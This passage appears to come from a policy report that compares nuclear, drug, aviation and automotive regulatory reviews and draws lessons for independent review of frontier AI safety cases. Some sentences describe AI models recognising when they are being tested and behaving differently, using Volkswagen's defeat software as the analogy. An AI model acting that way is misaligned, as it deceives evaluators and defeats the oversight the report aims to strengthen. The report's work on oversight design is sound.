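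Selya called the NRC's explanation for ending the old information-gathering powers "thin" because the agency had not analysed its past cases. The court still accepted it because agencies have more freedom over their procedures than over other rules. Cross-examination was a closer question, and Selya wrote that the court might well have rejected a complete ban. He warned that the NRC must allow cross-examination when the facts require it.

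The ruling settled whether the NRC could use informal hearings, but not whether informal hearings find as many errors as formal ones. The objection about experts also applies to AI, because a small research group may be able to question a company's engineers well but be unable to pay for its own tests. If the gatekeeper asks all the questions, the group loses its cheapest way to contribute.

### A hearing that nobody has to request

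The NRC must hold a hearing before it lets anyone build a reactor, even if nobody objects. Congress introduced this requirement in 1957 because the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. But the law does not define "hearing", so the NRC has been able to change what happens at one.

| Period | Form of the mandatory hearing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
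| Before July 2024 | Oral hearing after the staff's review, in recent years usually before the commissioners | Check that the review was adequate |
| July 2024 to June 2026 | Commissioners decide from written material | Check that the review was adequate |
| Since June 2026 | Public meeting near the start of the review, run by the staff | Share information and hear from the public |

The 2024 change followed *Revisiting the Mandatory Hearing Process at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a paper by the NRC's general counsel (Clark, 2024). JD Supra's *NRC Streamlines Mandatory Hearing* lists some of the options, including a purely written procedure, written material plus an informal meeting, and a simpler oral hearing. The NRC's chair, who had requested the paper, also asked whether the first application of its kind should get a different procedure.

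The commissioners chose to use only written material for power reactors. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *NRC streamlines mandatory hearing process* (2024), expected this to cut the process from four months to about eight weeks. The NRC used the written process for two construction permits, one for the Kemmerer Unit 1 power reactor and one for the Hermes 2 test reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

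Two years later, the NRC stopped using the hearing to check the staff's work. In *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), it removed a list of environmental findings that whoever ran the hearing had to make. It then issued its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), under which the hearing takes place about 30 days after the NRC accepts a complete application for review. Presentations typically last no more than an hour. Members of the public then have up to three hours to comment and ask questions, speaking for no more than five minutes at a time. The NRC (2026) announced the first use of the new format in August.

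The public could not take part in the earlier version. The new hearing lets people raise problems while the staff can still investigate them, but nobody can use it to question the staff's conclusions because the staff have not reached any yet.

#### The case for and against the change

The NRC argues that the reasons for the 1957 requirement no longer apply. Congress separated regulation from promotion in the 1970s, the country has 94 operating reactors, and anyone can read most licensing documents online. The agency also wants its staff to spend their time on the safety review instead of preparing for a second check of it.

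The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group, found in *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the older hearings delayed licensing by four to seven months and added 5% to 15% to the hours staff spent on a review. On a review as large as Turkey Point's, that would be roughly 4,500 to 13,000 hours. The group also found that the hearings had never led to findings different from the staff's.

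An unbroken run of agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if there were few hearings. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 hearings in a row changed nothing. A check that overturned one decision in ten would still produce such a run about 21% of the time. A count of changed findings would also miss any extra care the staff took because they expected the commissioners to question them. The administrative judges similarly thought that witnesses exaggerate less when they expect cross-examination.

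Critics object to losing a check on reactor licensing. In *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, TMIA, a group that monitors the Three Mile Island plant, points out that no commissioner has to attend the new hearing and that it produces no findings. Opponents can still request a contested hearing, but the NRC can dismiss the request on procedural grounds.

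The change weakens the second check, so the first check, the staff's review, matters more at a time when the NRC is losing experienced people. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

The NRC's reasons don't apply well to AI. Frontier AI is not a mature industry with decades of operating experience. A company board that decides whether to release its own model also has the conflict of interest that worried Congress in 1957, because it is responsible for both the product's success and its safety. The case for a compulsory second check is therefore stronger for such a board than for today's NRC.

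### Faster contested hearings

The NRC also proposed speeding up the hearings that opponents request, in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), after Congress and President Trump told it to license reactors faster. It estimated that the changes would save the government, industry and the public $51.7 million over five years. The agency planned to keep relying mainly on written arguments, with oral proceedings where necessary. The law firm Orrick supports reform in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), on the grounds that long disputes have sometimes concerned issues with little effect on safety.

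The final rule applies to cases opened on or after 3 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC expects most contested cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take fewer than six months.

Much of the time saved comes from starting evidence hearings earlier. They used to begin only after the staff had finished their review, but now begin as soon as practicable after the judges accept a contention. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said in The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) that a hearing would finish no later than the staff's technical review.

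An early hearing can reveal a problem before the company spends more money on a faulty design. However, opponents have to make their case without the staff's completed evaluation, which might have shown them the application's weaknesses. They can raise new points later, but after a set date they must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record.

An AI gatekeeper would face the same difficulty if it heard from critics before its own testers had finished. If the testers then found that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the critics would need a second chance to question the developer about that result.

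The rule also reduces the information that the parties receive. When the NRC defended its 2004 rules, it pointed out that its staff would prepare a hearing file giving everyone the relevant information at the start. National Law Review reports that the new rule abolishes this file and lets parties withhold non-public drafts and certain internal communications. The NRC justifies the change by saying that technology has made information easier to find. That is reasonable for published documents, but technology does not help parties find non-public drafts, which can show what a company believed before it settled on its final wording.

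Objectors must now also state whether something in the application is inadequate or missing, a requirement that could be useful in an AI review. Barrett and colleagues objected both that the awareness tests in DeepMind's safety case overlapped heavily and that the case lacked a description of human oversight. A developer can often fix an omission by supplying a document, while answering a complaint about inadequacy may require new tests.

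The NRC dropped two of its more restrictive proposals after public comment. Non-lawyers can still represent organisations, and objectors do not have to argue their whole case before the judges decide whether to hear it.

### Sampling in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more on discussion between its inspectors and the company than on courtroom-style hearings. The company that will operate the plant is responsible for the safety case and must get an independent assessment from people who did not write it. ONR inspectors then examine a sample of the case, concentrating on the parts that matter most to safety and on anything new or unusual.

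When ONR assesses a new reactor design, it grades its questions by how serious the problem might be:

- A regulatory query asks for clarification or more information.
- A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall that the company will need to do more work to resolve.
- A regulatory issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design.

An AI gatekeeper could send a query asking how many attempts the model got at each task. It could make an observation if a study of novices had no comparison group, and raise an issue if the developer could not show that its monitoring covered the agents it was about to deploy. From these grades, the company can tell how much work to expect and which problems could stop the release. METR also grades its objections, but by how much they affect a report's conclusions, and it cannot stop a release.

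Sampling saves time and also tests the company's own checking. Suppose a safety case has 100 sections and the company's independent assessors have approved them all. The inspectors read 20 and find serious errors in three. If the other 80 sections are similar, about 12 also contain serious errors. The number may be lower, because the inspectors chose difficult sections. Even so, correcting the three sections would not be enough. The inspectors would also need to find out why the assessors had missed the errors, and the company would have to check the remaining sections again.

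## How do drug regulators check a written application?

Drug regulators rarely run their own trials. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States designs the trials, pays for them and writes up the results. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decide whether to approve the drug, largely from the company's file. An AI developer that tests its own model is in a similar position, but a drug company must collect much of its evidence under rules that make results harder to hide or change later.

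### Why the FDA can rely on a company's file

A company must register most trials beyond the earliest stage on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, before anyone knows whether the drug works. The registration must state the main outcome the trial will measure. If the company later leaves a registered trial out of its application, reviewers know the trial exists and can ask what happened.

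Companies also choose their endpoints (the outcomes that will count as success) and their statistical methods before they see the results, often after discussing them with the FDA. Otherwise, a company could measure 20 outcomes and report the best one. If the drug did nothing and each outcome had an independent 5% chance of looking favourable, at least one of the 20 would look favourable 64% of the time.

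Such agreements can break down. In July 2026, an FDA panel considered deramiocel, a cell therapy from Capricor for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* describes a dispute between Capricor and the FDA over which statistical plan and endpoints to use. Capricor's chief executive had believed the FDA supported the company's plan. An AI gatekeeper that agrees on success criteria with a developer should therefore keep a dated copy that both have signed.

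The company also submits data on each patient's visits, test results and side effects. FDA rules require computer systems holding such records to keep an audit trail, which logs who changed an entry, when, and what the entry was before. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

The FDA also has to check evidence outside the file, because an audit trail can't prove that a patient existed, even if it shows when someone changed that patient's blood pressure reading from 150 to 130.

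### From reanalysis to inspection

A team of doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists reviews each application. With patient-level data, the statisticians can recalculate the company's results and test its assumptions.

Suppose a company gives 200 patients a drug and 200 a placebo. In the drug group, 120 patients recover and 30 drop out, and in the placebo group, 100 recover and 10 drop out. If the company leaves out the dropouts, the recovery rates are 71% and 53%, a difference of 18 percentage points. If an FDA statistician counts dropouts as patients who did not recover, the rates are 60% and 50%, and the difference falls to 10 points. The company's arithmetic is correct, but almost half the apparent benefit comes from leaving out the dropouts.

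Reviewers send the company written information requests when they need an explanation or another analysis. Meanwhile, inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with original medical records, laboratory reports and consent forms. Other inspectors check whether the factory can make the drug consistently and whether its laboratory records match the application. The FDA then approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the problems that prevent approval.

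A reviewer of an AI evaluation could do the equivalent of a clinic visit by picking some reported scores and tracing them to the original transcripts on the developer's servers. Checking only copies chosen by the developer would be weaker.

### Europe's question rounds and its raw-data pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has relied more on companies' own analyses. Its committee for human medicines has mainly worked from summaries and trial reports, whose format does not directly allow further analysis, according to CenterWatch's *EMA Gears Up for Raw Data Review Pilot Program*. In the example above, a European assessor would normally have had to ask the company to recalculate the recovery rates.

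Assessors from national agencies examine the application for the EMA, and around day 120 the EMA's committee sends the company a combined list of questions. The day count pauses while the company answers. Around day 180, the committee can send a shorter list of outstanding issues. If serious doubts remain, the company can defend its case in person in an oral explanation. The committee then gives its opinion, which is due by day 210.

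The committee can therefore reserve its meeting time for disagreements that two rounds of writing did not resolve. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic similarly began with a written checklist, followed by calls on some of the remaining topics.

In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies volunteered to submit patient-level data. The interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. Assessors could answer some of their own questions from the data, so they sent fewer questions to companies. Agencies that were not leading a review also analysed the data and used the results in their comments.

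Of the participants surveyed, 83% saw a benefit for assessment in at least one area, and 93% thought the data could help inspectors plan their work and choose which trial sites to visit. For example, inspectors could look for a clinic that reported far fewer side effects than the others. Participants thought detailed statistical analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were hard to weigh.

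This evidence is modest because it comes from volunteers' opinions, and the report gives no count of errors found or decisions changed. The EMA also found that expertise varied between agencies and that the agencies needed more statistical programmers. An AI gatekeeper that demands raw transcripts would also need people who can analyse them.

The pilot had included nine applications by November 2024, according to EMA's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024). Pink Sheet's *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews* reports that the agency has extended it "until further notice". The European Commission has proposed requiring companies to submit raw data with every initial application.

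### What advisory committees add

For some difficult decisions, the FDA seeks advice from a committee of outside experts, which usually includes patient or consumer representatives. Members read papers from the company and the FDA, question both in public, and usually vote, but the FDA does not have to follow their advice. The process is much shorter than the peanut butter hearing.

FDA decisions usually match the votes of the agency's advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They found that FDA decisions matched 88% of the votes they were able to compare. Decisions matched 97% of votes to approve a new drug and 67% of votes against.

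These figures suggest that the FDA is more lenient than its advisers. But *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covered drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations and was stricter than its advisers in 75% of those cases. Much of the conflict may come from timing, since Daval and colleagues found a pattern similar to the 2019 paper's when they measured new-drug decisions after one year.

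| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had approved despite a "no" vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| FDA had not approved despite a "yes" vote | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Share of disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 73% | 20% |

The later totals exclude votes that a second meeting replaced. Many drugs that received a "no" vote eventually won approval, sometimes after new evidence appeared. The FDA rarely asked the committee to consider that evidence. It held second votes on eight drugs, and committees switched from opposition to support on six of them.

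#### Why agreement does not measure added value

A committee can easily reach a high rate of agreement with the FDA. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 162 of the 207 new drugs in this comparison, so a committee that always voted "yes" would have matched 78% of the FDA's decisions, assuming its votes did not influence the FDA.

Even a much higher rate would not show that committees changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the agency or may just predict what it was already going to do. The FDA could also organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants. In the invented example below, FDA staff form a view on 100 drugs before the committees vote.

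| | Committees without influence | Committees with influence |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that match the staff's initial view | 88 | 70 |
| Votes that change the FDA's mind | 0 | 18 |
| Votes that the FDA rejects | 12 | 12 |
| Final agreement | 88% | 88% |

Measuring the committee's influence would require a record of the staff's view before each meeting. The FDA's briefing papers sometimes nearly provide one. Before a July 2026 meeting on Replimune's melanoma treatment RP1, reviewers wrote that the main trial was "not interpretable" because they could not separate RP1's effect from that of the drug given with it. The committee voted 10–3 for approval, and the FDA approved RP1 in August, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. The vote may have changed the outcome, but cancer specialists had also campaigned for the drug, and the FDA's leadership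 had changed since the agency last rejected RP1.

Committees can also be useful without changing a decision. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist quoted in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, points out that outside experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the FDA has considered. Members' explanations of their votes can also include objections that a gatekeeper would miss if it saw only the vote count. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 9% of members' explanations described the choice as difficult, most often because of an unconvincing analysis that the company had devised after the trial.

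#### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025, its head of drug evaluation, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs because he considered them redundant and a lot of work. He argued that publishing complete response letters would give the public similar insight. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that these letters explain a rejection after the fact, while a meeting lets the FDA get advice before it decides.

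The FDA held only seven such meetings in 2025 and went against the committee after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. From 2020 to 2024, it went against 16% of votes. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the change is weak evidence that the FDA has become more willing to disagree with its committees.

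Meetings on individual drugs resumed in July 2026, after Marty Makary left as FDA commissioner. In September, the agency announced a national search for new committee members (FDA, 2026). The policy could change again, because the agency got another acting commissioner in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

A panel's value also depends on who sits on it. Under Makary, the FDA held some discussions with hand-picked experts. A critic of one, on hormone therapy, said the public had no chance to review the materials or comment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has called for the FDA to be more open about how it judges advisory committee members' conflicts of interest (GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026). An AI company that chose its own expert panel would face the same objection.

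### Ketek and study 3014

Aventis, later part of Sanofi-Aventis, applied to sell the antibiotic Ketek in 2000. The FDA was concerned about liver damage and wanted more safety data, so in 2001 and 2002 the company ran study 3014. The study enrolled more than 24,000 patients through ordinary doctors' offices, and about half took Ketek. If the drug caused serious liver damage in one patient in 4,000, only about three of those taking it would be expected to have it. Missing or invented records at a few clinics could have hidden those cases.

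The written results suggested Ketek was as safe as the comparison drug. FDA inspectors then made a routine visit to the clinic that had enrolled the most patients (more than 400) and found serious problems. The doctor in charge, Anne Kirkman-Campbell, pleaded guilty to fraud in October 2003 and received a 57-month prison sentence. Her patients made up less than 2% of the study, so removing them would barely have changed the totals. But the FDA also found problems at other clinics and eventually decided it could not trust the study.

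Ann Marie Cisneros, who had monitored Kirkman-Campbell's clinic for the contractor running the trial, told Congress in 2008 that she had seen signs of fraud before the inspectors did and had reported them. *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (Barnes, 2007) reports that the FDA accused Sanofi-Aventis in a 2007 warning letter of knowingly submitting unreliable data, and that the company denied it.

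The FDA handled the discovery badly. In January 2003 an advisory committee considered study 3014 and recommended approving Ketek, but FDA managers had not told its members about the suspected fraud. Officials later said they had wanted to protect the criminal investigation. Some members thought the agency should have told them, in confidence if necessary. The vote was therefore a poor indication of whether the evidence was sound.

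FDA managers also failed to follow up properly on the criminal investigators' advice. The lead agent had recommended a task force to find out how far the fraud extended, but the agency had no system for tracking such recommendations, according to a letter from the senator whose staff investigated the case (Grassley, 2007).

The FDA approved Ketek in April 2004 on the basis of earlier trials and reports of side effects from other countries. Side-effect reports miss many cases because doctors do not report every one. Officials said they had used study 3014 only to look for evidence "against the drug", as quoted in Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. This is a reasonable way to use a distrusted study, because a company has little reason to invent harm. An AI gatekeeper could take a dangerous result from a flawed test seriously without treating a good result as reassurance.

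The FDA did not follow this rule in public. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from the Office of Senator Grassley, describes how the agency cited study 3014 in its safety information about Ketek in January 2006, after doctors reported three cases of severe liver damage, including one death. A gatekeeper that stops trusting a piece of evidence needs to mark it clearly so that colleagues do not use it again.

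### Ranbaxy's invented test dates

A company that makes a generic copy of a drug has to show that the copy contains the same active ingredient, that the body absorbs it in a similar way, and that it remains stable in storage. The company does not repeat the large trials. To check stability, a laboratory stores samples under set conditions and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months.

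Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, admitted that in 2006 and 2007 it gave the FDA false dates for some of these tests. It had run some of them weeks or months later than it reported. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. The results and dates would have looked plausible to someone reading the file.

Dinesh Thakur gathered evidence of false data while working at Ranbaxy and alerted the FDA in 2005, after leaving the company. Inspectors then found poor records and inadequate stability testing at a Ranbaxy factory. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of 30 drugs from two of the company's plants, according to Eban (2013), in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling adulterated drugs*. The FDA stopped reviewing some of Ranbaxy's applications in 2009.

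In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million. Four of the charges were for false statements, and Thakur was entitled to $48.6 million, according to Down To Earth's *Ranbaxy to pay $500 million to settle cases in US*. The threat of prosecution had not stopped the company from lying, and the penalty came about eight years after Thakur first contacted the FDA.

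Rewards can make detection more likely by giving insiders a reason to come forward. Thakur was paid under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers from those who defraud it. An AI company's employee could normally use that law to report a false safety claim only if the claim had cost the government money, for example because the government had bought the model.

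### Which supports AI safety evidence has

AI reviewers have access to some of the same checks, but mostly when a developer agrees to them.

| Support for a drug application | Position for AI safety evidence |
|---|---|
| Public registration of trials | Largely missing; a reviewer usually cannot compare the reported tests with an earlier public list |
| Endpoints fixed in advance | Partial; some developers publish danger thresholds, but often without the specific results that would change their conclusions |
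| Patient-level data | Some reviewers receive transcripts or run their own analyses, under agreements with the developer |
| Audit trails | Developers keep logs, but no established standard ensures that outsiders can detect altered or missing entries |
| Inspection of clinics and factories | Embedded evaluators do similar work at a few companies, by invitation |
| Penalties for false statements | Dependent on which law applies and on the chance of detection |
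| Public expert panels | No regular equivalent for model releases |

Reporting standards such as STREAM improve the written account of a test, but they do not fill the gaps in registration or inspection.

Even with every support in the table, AI evidence would remain weaker in some respects. A drug trial can directly measure whether patients recover or suffer harm, whereas an AI safety test often measures a skill, from which the reviewer must infer the danger. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. And a drug manufacturer must keep making the drug it tested or justify a change, while an AI developer may update a model or its tools within weeks of the review.

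## How have written safety files hidden hazards, and what exposed them?

FDA inspectors uncovered the fraud in Ketek's study 3014 by visiting a clinic. Officials have also approved aircraft and cars, and let a damaged spacecraft keep flying, because of reassuring documents that contained no fabricated data. In those cases, investigators found that the people who signed off had not read the file, had not heard about a change, had trusted a test that differed from normal use, or had missed a warning in a briefing.

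### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air pipe. The UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) reports the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation into why nobody had dealt with this danger.

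BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

In the summary reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports, and the project team did not read them carefully. The team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

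People who had no part in writing the Nimrod safety case had useful knowledge. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that none of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped to write it, and that very few knew it existed. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being written, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* in *The Nimrod Review* describes a 1998 warning about staff shortages and the strain of keeping old aircraft flying, which officials dismissed as "crew-room level" comment.

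Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety only in the conditions it covers. The Nimrod did not have permanent equipment for refuelling in the air until about 1989, and the RAF used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s.

BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt about the cause is reasonable because most of the wreckage disappeared, but anyone who read the hazard list in 2004 could have seen that the analysis was unfinished. Asking BAE Systems at the handover which hazards were still open would have forced it to disclose the number or lie.

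### The change to the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a program called MCAS to wrongly push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the engines' position could tip the nose too high.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. After flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the program act at low speed too. The safety assessment it had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still contained the old figure.

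A U.S. House committee found that Boeing had not shared critical changes to MCAS with the FAA and had dismissed employees' concerns about MCAS's reliance on one sensor, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the engineers responsible for certifying it did not. A developer therefore has to tell the reviewers whose conclusions depend on a change, because telling someone else at the same agency may achieve nothing.

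Boeing also described MCAS as a modification of an existing system. In a preliminary report quoted by Good Morning America, the committee concluded that Boeing had played down the system's novelty to avoid FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. When reviewers examine new features more closely than old ones, developers have a reason to describe new features as old.

After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed the certification of MCAS. Its draft report found that Boeing had met every requirement, but implied that Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions, including about how fast pilots would react. The draft was still under review when the second aircraft crashed, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020). Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds,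 but one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test.

The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Better questions would not have solved that problem, because the experts had already reached a conclusion.

An AI developer could make a change like Boeing's without altering the model. Suppose it tests a coding agent that can only suggest changes to software, and later lets the agent install them without approval. The agent's error rate may stay the same, but each error can now do more damage. A gatekeeper that required notice only of new model versions would miss this. It should also require notice when the developer gives a model more permissions, connects it to new tools or removes a human check.

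### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official US emissions tests, so the results in its applications for approval could be accurate, but the company left out why the cars passed. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

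Besides reading Volkswagen's documents, the EPA required manufacturers to test cars already in use and tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory. Neither programme revealed the problem. The cars would probably have passed any further laboratory tests that their software could recognise, whoever ran them.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on the road instead. In 2014 they found high emissions in cars with Volkswagen's older pollution controls and in cars with its newer ones, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

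The road tests showed that something was wrong, but not why. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015 it admitted what the software did, after the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, had demanded an explanation and made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without one (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* gives the regulator's account). The road tests gave the regulators a specific question to ask, and their power to refuse approval gave Volkswagen a strong reason not to evade it.

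A week after announcing Volkswagen's violations, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might add tests to look for software that recognises emissions testing. An AI gatekeeper could likewise keep some tests secret and make others resemble ordinary work. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could explain it. If an AI model learns during training to recognise tests, its developer may not know and so could not disclose it when questioned.

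### The warning at the bottom of a slide

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, presented their analysis of the possible damage in slides. NASA's managers concluded that the foam posed no danger to the flight. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

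One slide about the foam strike on Columbia had a reassuring heading about the safety margin in earlier tests. At the bottom, the engineers noted that the conditions of the strike were far outside those tests. The blog post *Death by PowerPoint*, by McDreeamie Musings, calls this the most important fact on the slide and counts more than 100 words before the dozen that stated it. The foam that hit Columbia had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests.

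The official investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it "addresses a life-threatening situation". They cited an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, according to *The Columbia Evidence* on his website. Tufte objected that its six levels of headings, bullet points and brackets broke the argument into fragments. His *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* adds that a second review board also judged technical reports better than slides for this kind of work.

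The boards had seen hundreds of NASA presentations, but they did not run an experiment comparing managers who read a paper with managers who saw slides. Design Observer (2003) argued that PowerPoint was probably not a major cause of the accident. The managers' behaviour gives that view some support, because a manager who had already decided that the foam was harmless might have skimmed a paper too. According to an account reproduced by The Cynefin Co, Linda Ham, who chaired a meeting on 24 January, repeatedly said there that the foam was not a safety concern. She cut off an engineering manager who was describing the uncertainties. Managers also did not pursue engineers' requests for images of the wing from military cameras.

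After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a section of shuttle wing, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. An image of the wing taken during the flight might have shown damage, while a better report could only have made the engineers' uncertainty clearer.

The Nimrod's safety case also won approval during a slide presentation. In both cases the decision-makers met the experts, but the meeting replaced careful reading. Haddon-Cave recommended discouraging PowerPoint because audiences watch instead of thinking. A gatekeeper could ask for the full technical paper several days before a developer's briefing and use the meeting for questions.

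### Which check would have helped

The table gives a judgement, made with hindsight, of how much each check could have contributed before the harm occurred.

| Case | Closer reading | Questions to engineers or users | Notice of changes | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | High: the hazard list was unfinished | High: crews knew the aircraft | Some: refuelling equipment added a source of fuel | Some: an inspection of the compartment |
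| 737 MAX | Low: the assessment was out of date | High: staff had raised the single sensor | High | High: ordinary pilots facing a faulty sensor in a simulator |
| Volkswagen | Low: the results looked normal | Low until outsiders had evidence | Low | High, but only on the road |
| Columbia | High, if managers had received a full paper | High: engineers had doubts | Low | High: images of the wing |

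Questioning does well in three of the four cases because employees or users already had relevant knowledge, but most of them were not the people presenting the evidence. A reviewer who questioned only BAE Systems' managers at the handover would not have heard from the ground crews, and one who relied on Boeing's official description of MCAS would not have heard from the staff who objected to the single sensor.

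Closer reading would have done little to expose the problems with the 737 MAX or Volkswagen's diesel cars, though it is the check that takes the least effort. A reader could have recalculated every figure in Volkswagen's applications without learning about the software that turned on full emissions controls only during tests.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose approach DeepMind's reviewers borrowed for their counter-cases, argues that the format itself encourages some of these failures. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's.

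She thinks the bias can spread to the regulator. In the mailing-list discussion *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), one participant summarised her concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as opponents. She also warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little of it making the system safer. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* makes this argument and cites the Nimrod as an example.

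The Nimrod fits her description well. The other cases suggest a wider problem, because none involved a British-style safety case. Boeing had to satisfy detailed certification rules, Volkswagen had to meet a numerical limit, and NASA's managers were judging damage during a flight. Officials in all three still accepted a conclusion that suited the organisation.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist in the same discussion, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it was such a big problem. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a later message, reports that some companies present the same evidence to civil aviation authorities and safety-case regulators, and assessors approach it in the same way. This claim rests on one person's experience. Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that Ladkin had defined the bias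 much more narrowly than psychologists do.

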